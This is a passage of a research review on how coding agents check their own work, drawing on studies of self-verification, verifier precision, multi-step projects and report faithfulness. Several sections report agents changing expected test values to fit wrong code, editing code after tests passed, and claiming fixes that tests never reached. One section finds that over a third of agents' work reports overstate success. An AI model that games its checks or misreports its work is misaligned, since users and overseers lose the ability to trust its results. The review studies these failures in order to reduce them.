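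Even a valid test can lead to an incomplete fix. In one bug report, administration pages in the web framework Django displayed Chinese characters as codes. The problem affected both an editable form and a read-only page. The generated test had the correct expected output but covered only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass, and submitted the fix with the read-only page still broken.

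Guo and colleagues built SWE-Doctor to address both weaknesses. It splits the report into separate requirements and writes a test for each. It runs the tests in a debugger, where it can pause the program and inspect variables. It then records where the fault seems to be and how it leads to the failure. The agent uses these records to write the fix, instead of just trying to make the tests pass, and checks that it has covered every requirement before submitting.

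Across five models, SWE-Doctor solved an average of 59.4% of 107 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 50.5% for mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Doctor led by only two points, 75.7% to 73.7%, and cost nearly twice as much per bug.

A smaller experiment on 50 bugs, with GPT-5.4-mini, suggests that the debugger helps when the tests are wrong. For bugs with valid tests, SWE-Doctor solved 60.0% with or without the debugging step. For bugs whose tests failed even on the fixed code, it solved 53.1% with debugging and 40.6% without. This difference of about four bugs is weak evidence, but it fits the results with traces. A test with a wrong expected output still runs the program, and the values the program computes along the way can help locate the fault.

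## What an agent's own check says about whether the task is done

A coding agent usually checks its work in more than one way before deciding whether to stop. It may reread its code, compile it, run the project's tests and write a few of its own. To find out how far agents can trust these checks, Luo and colleagues ran ten agents three times each on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, and graded both the candidate solution and the final one.

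### Ten agents on 89 tasks

The table gives the average and range across the ten agents. The rows about checks cover only the first round of checks on each candidate.

| | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that were correct | 31.93% | 12–49% |
| Wrong candidates in which a check exposed an error | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Correct candidates that passed | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Candidates with an exposed error that were really wrong | 92.65% | 85–99% |
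| Candidates that passed and were really correct | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24–76% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% | 27–79% |

The agents checked 99.53% of their candidates, although Terminus-2, the program that ran them, did not tell them to. But even listing a directory and seeing the expected file counted as a passing check, and some of the wrong candidates that passed may have been tested no further.

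The detection rate also favors the agents, because the models that labelled the runs counted an error as detected whenever a check's output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. The agents may therefore have overlooked some of the unrepaired errors rather than tried and failed to fix them.

Across the ten agents, repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign of how much recovery matters. But the correlation would be high anyway, because successful repairs count toward final accuracy and stronger models tend to do better on both.

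The 51.52% figure applies to the earliest complete draft after its first checks. Agents often kept working after that, so the figure is not the chance that an agent's finished work is correct.

### Why a reported error is more reliable than a pass

Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidates, of which 320 are correct and 680 wrong, as in the study. At the average rates, the checks pass about 289 of the correct candidates and 262 of the wrong ones, so only 52% of the candidates that pass are correct. The checks report an error in about 418 of the wrong candidates and 31 of the correct ones, so 93% of the candidates with a reported error are wrong.

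Bayes' rule gives a formula for a verifier's precision that extends this calculation to any mix of candidates. The table uses the study's average rates and excludes the few checks that gave no usable result.

| Candidates that are correct | Passes that are right | Reported errors that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 98% |
| 32% | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 98% | 25% |

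Part of the asymmetry comes from the checks themselves. A wrong candidate is about 6.3 times as likely as a correct one to produce an error, but a correct candidate is only about 2.3 times as likely as a wrong one to pass. This would be expected if most checks are narrow, because correct work seldom fails a narrow check, while plenty of wrong work can still pass.

The rest of the asymmetry comes from task difficulty, and the asymmetry reverses when tasks are easy. If 80% of candidates are correct, a pass is more reliable than a reported error. If 95% are correct, three out of four reported errors are false alarms, so an agent should look for a mistake in its test before looking for one in its code.

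The ten agents already show some of this. When Qwen3.5-9B, which had the worst candidates, reported an error, the error was real 99% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, which tied with GPT-5.5 for the best candidates, the figure was 85%.

The table is somewhat too optimistic about strong agents because it keeps the false acceptance rate fixed. GPT-5.5's checks caught only about half of its errors. At its rates, if 80% of its candidates were correct, a pass would be right about 88% of the time instead of the table's 90%. An agent also has to estimate what share of its candidates are correct on a given kind of task, and its estimates tend to be too high. Its operators can get a better figure from its past results on similar work.

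### More improvement than the first checks explain

Revision helps when an agent repairs more wrong answers than it breaks correct ones. At the average rates, repairing the errors found in the first round of checks should add

0.681 × 0.614 × 0.494 = 20.6 percentage points.

The checks, however, wrongly reject at most 9.75% of correct candidates. Even if the agent broke all of these while revising, it would lose only 3.1 points. The formula therefore predicts that revision will gain between 17.5 and 20.6 points. The actual gain averaged 25.4 points and ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 for individual agents.

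The difference isn't explained by the error that multiplying averages can introduce. Doing the calculation separately for each agent gives a mean gain of 18.5 points from first-round repairs, which leaves about 7 points unexplained.

The missing points probably come from errors that agents fixed after a candidate had passed their first checks. An agent can reread the task, try another input or rewrite part of the candidate, and the repair rate doesn't count errors fixed this way. If these later fixes account for the missing points, agents eventually corrected about a quarter of the wrong candidates they had initially passed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose accuracy rose by 36.5 points, the share would be more than half.

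These figures are rough. The study defines a candidate as the earliest complete attempt, even if the agent considers it a draft, so some of the later improvement may just be the agent finishing its work. The three labelling models agreed on exactly where the candidate was complete in only 74.29% of runs. Still, an agent that stopped at its first pass would apparently have missed a good part of the improvement.

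### Mistakes that survive in real projects

Stopping too early does more harm when someone builds on the result. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent carried out the requests in order, starting a new conversation for each one and building on the code it had left from the previous ones. Hidden tests graded every submission, but the agent never saw the results.

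Starting from the developers' own code, the ten agents completed about 95% of single requests. They completed only 51% of the chains, even though a chain counted as complete if all its hidden tests passed at the end, regardless of earlier failures. Much of the drop is due to compounding, since an agent with a 95% chance of completing each request would get through 20 independent requests 36% of the time. The agents got through 39% of the chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test.

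An unnoticed mistake also made later requests harder. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be difficult anyway, so Cuadron and Gupta also had agents attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from the code with the mistake. When they started from their own code that had passed the hidden tests, they did almost as well as when they started from the developers' code.

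The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta report that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. This may understate the value of testing if agents test the harder requests more thoroughly. For nearly all the models, agents failed most often because they had broken something the request didn't mention, which an agent will not discover if it tests only its new feature.

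### Six ways to pass one's own tests with wrong code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined what agents had checked before they submitted wrong code. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. Six models worked on the tasks in two agent programs and could run their code as often as they liked within a budget.

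The agents submitted a solution in 926 of 1,020 runs, and 677 of those solutions (about 73%) were correct. The table shows what was wrong with the checking in the 249 runs where the submitted solution was incorrect. A run can appear in more than one row.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | The agent tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
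| Only general properties | 70.3% | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that the method was right |
| Same error in code and test | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | The agent edited a formula after its tests had passed and submitted it untested |
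| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | The agent allowed an error larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would pass |

Language models assigned these labels. Three of them agreed completely on 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth decided the rest, so the exact shares are uncertain. The study also left out successful runs, many of which may have had equally narrow tests. The table therefore can't show how likely a narrow test is to miss an error.

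With that caution, narrow testing appears more than twice as often as a misunderstanding present in both the code and its tests. This fits the earlier result that models find it harder to choose an input that exposes a fault than to work out the correct output for that input.

### True results that don't support the claim

Sometimes a test passes and its expected output is right, but the feature still doesn't work. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced one such case in the web framework Django. Programs often hold back output temporarily, and calling `flush()` is supposed to send it immediately. Django wrapped its output in an object whose `flush()` did nothing.

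Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, made every write to the object trigger a flush but did not fix the `flush()` call itself. The official test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying output had received a flush at any point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed.

Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush()`, and the patched version failed. The patch also made Django crash on outputs that allow writing but have no flush function, which it had previously accepted. The official test correctly detected whether a flush had occurred, but both the agent and the benchmark treated the result as evidence of what had caused the flush.

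A check may also never reach the code it was meant to test. On another Django bug, the model Devstral Small 2 used an undefined name in a function that Django's test program needs in order to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, yet the agent claimed to have fixed the bug. When Gao restored the original function just long enough for the tests to start, both failed.

Before that, the tests should have been recorded as unknown, since a crash at the start is not evidence about the behaviour a test covers. The crash still needs investigation, because the agent's edit may have caused it, as it did here.

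Gao studied small models on 31 tasks and doesn't estimate how common such cases are. But these cases suggest checking whether any passing test reached the operation in question and whether that operation produced the result.

### When another look is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's work has passed its checks so far and is correct with probability q. The revision formula, with q as the initial accuracy, gives the expected gain in accuracy from another round of checks. Another round is worthwhile if this gain, multiplied by the value of a correct solution, exceeds the value of the resources it uses.

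At the average rates in the terminal study, the repairs would add about 15 points if q is 52%, but only 3 if q is 90%. These figures assume the new check can catch errors the old one misses. If it can, passing the new check raises the chance that the work is correct from 52% to about 72%. If the agent just repeats the old check, the chance stays at 52%.

With q at 90%, the effect of another look depends on how easily the agent breaks correct work. If it breaks half of the correct work it wrongly rejects, accuracy falls by about 1.4 points. Recent agents seem to break much less. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some of their correct submissions had failed, about 98% of the resulting revisions left the work correct, so for those models a false alarm mostly wastes time.

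That result may not apply to an agent's own faulty tests. The models were told only that something had failed, whereas a test with a wrong expected output gives an agent a specific wrong result to aim for. False alarms also accumulate. In chains of 20 requests, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the outside feedback.

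An agent can also save money by choosing when to check its next action. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had the model MiniMax-M2.7 propose five possible next actions at selected steps and choose the best one. They tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Steps at which the agent compared actions | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00× |
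| All | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While fixing the code | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| While closing the task | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Closing steps made up only 4% of all steps, and comparing actions there gave the best result with the least extra computation. But the difference from no comparison is only about six tasks. It could easily be chance, because it comes from comparing a single run with the average of three runs whose scores varied by more than a point.

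Even if the improvement is real, it is expensive. Across 500 tasks, a 29% increase in cost equals the cost of 145 ordinary attempts, or about 26 for each additional task solved. This excludes the cost of the second model that identified the closing steps.

Zou and colleagues got better value from a small model trained to decide when to compare actions and which one to take. With it, the agent solved 77.2% of the tasks at 1.09 times the cost, so each additional solved task cost about as much as five ordinary attempts. The small model also raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in its training data, from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. These figures exclude the cost of the small model itself, and the researchers chose its settings for MiniMax-M2.7 partly using tasks from the same benchmark.

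In these experiments the models chose between next actions, so the results don't show how well they would accept or reject a finished patch. Another comparison suggests they would struggle. MiniMax-M2.7 made three complete attempts at each task, and would have solved 82.2% of the tasks if the best attempt had always been chosen. When the model chose for itself, it solved 75.9%, which is hardly more than it solved with one attempt and cost 3.5 times as much.

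### Evidence that the model did not write

If an agent has misunderstood the task, more tests based on the same understanding won't help. The agent needs an expected result from somewhere else, such as the project's existing tests, a worked example in the request, an older program that does the same job, or the user.

Asking another model to read the code is an unreliable check, at least for mistakes that have already survived testing. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong, and had them judge each implementation separately. The verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The test was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, which probably removed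 the obvious mistakes.

A separate tester that runs the code may do better. In an exploratory experiment by Hamdi and colleagues, one model wrote the program and another wrote the tests. The tester could run the program but not read it, kept its tests from one version to the next, and decided when to submit.

In one run, the programmer's first version matched a known solution almost perfectly, but the tester found that it failed under other loads and on other shapes. The tester later noticed that shifting the whole boundary of an object didn't shift its interior. The programmer traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version was correct.

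With GPT-6 Astra as programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions (93%) were correct. With the roles reversed, 75 (88%) were correct. Without running any code, Astra was right 82% of the time and Fable 87%, so Fable gained only about a point on average. Neither model was evaluated running code without a tester, so running the code may explain much of the improvement.

Even very little outside information can help. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents after each failed request that verification had failed, and allowed one repair, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Starting again on the same code without that message did not help. But the message also raised the share of chains in which a repair or later change broke a passing test, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

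Outside evidence is most valuable when the request is ambiguous, when the agent based every expected output on its own reading of the task, or when later work will depend on the result. In the duplicate-removal task, one before-and-after example from the user would show which copy of each item to keep.

### When to stop revising

An agent has good reason to stop when it has evidence for each requirement and has not changed the work since collecting that evidence. Fifteen of the wrong finite element submissions contained changes made after the last test. Fourteen of these came from an agent program that allowed submission whenever the latest run had ended without an error, even if that run had not used the submitted code.

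When a test fails, the agent should work out whether the fault lies in the code, the test or the environment before revising the code. If it decides that the test is wrong, it needs a reason from the task itself. Otherwise it may adjust the test or its reading of the result until the wrong code looks right, as agents did in 30 of the finite element runs.

Repeated failure with no new information is another reason to stop. Cuadron and Gupta kept telling GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 that their repairs had failed. The models had fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one round and 54% to 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of being told only that the repair had failed. After a few failed repairs, an agent should usually look for a more informative test or ask the user instead of trying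 again. If it can do neither, it should stop and report that the task is not done.

### What to report

Users often see only the agent's report, and many reports claim too much. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

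They also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the success of the work. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up such a claim.

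Yang and colleagues require evidence to match the object, conditions and state of the claim it supports. A test of an earlier version does not support a claim about the current version, nor does a test of one input support a claim about all inputs. An agent can follow this rule by reporting each requirement as checked, failed or unchecked, along with what it ran.

| Requirement | What happened | Status |
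|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicates from numbers and keeps their order | `[3,1,3]` returned `[3,1]` after the last edit | Checked on this input |
| Works when the items are themselves lists | `[[1],[1]]` stopped with an error | Failed |
| Leaves the rest of the project working | The test program crashed before any test began | Unchecked, cause of crash unknown |

Including the test command and its output is more useful than a short summary of the tests, because it lets the reader check the evidence. Models can reach the right verdict and still misdescribe that evidence. In an experiment by Gao, two models were given test records and asked to report the facts, a verdict and how far the verdict applied. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but they misstated the facts in 16 responses and claimed more than the records supported in 11 others.

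Software can catch many of these overstatements. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Checking a report this way is probably easier than judging the code, since the detector needs only a record of what the agent ran and what came back.

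### Training agents to check their work

Luo and colleagues gave similar rules to a strong model, GLM-5.2, and used it to teach weaker models. The teacher had to collect evidence after the last change, avoid taking expected results from the code under test, and find out whether a failure came from the work or from the check. It also had to stop once every core requirement had strong evidence.

In their method, the weaker model works until it has a complete candidate solution. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, checks the solution and repairs it if necessary. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the official grader, remove the teacher's instructions, and train the weaker model to imitate the teacher's part of each run. The weaker model therefore learns to deal with the kinds of mistakes it makes. The table compares this with training on the teacher's complete runs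 on the same tasks.

| Model | Before training | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.59% | 27.72% | 36.33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.44% | 55.06% | 63.30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.20% | 45.32% | 49.81% |

Training on checks and repairs added 9.74 to 16.85 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training did not cover, it changed scores by −2.2 to +4.3 points, while training on complete runs lowered them by 6.4 to 25.9 points.

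A further experiment on the 9B model supports training a model on its own mistakes. The model solved 33.33% of the tasks when the candidates in its training data were its own and 29.21% when they were the teacher's. Candidates from two other Qwen models gave results in between, but these results varied so much from run to run that the order means little.

Better checking can't account for the whole improvement, because the share of correct candidates also rose, by 5.5 points on average, even though the models had trained only on what comes after a candidate. The gain between candidate and final solution rose by an average of 7.2 points. After training, fewer than 2% of runs turned a correct candidate into a wrong final solution. Luo and colleagues don't report separate detection and repair rates for the trained models, so it is unclear whether the models became better at noticing their errors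 or only at fixing them.
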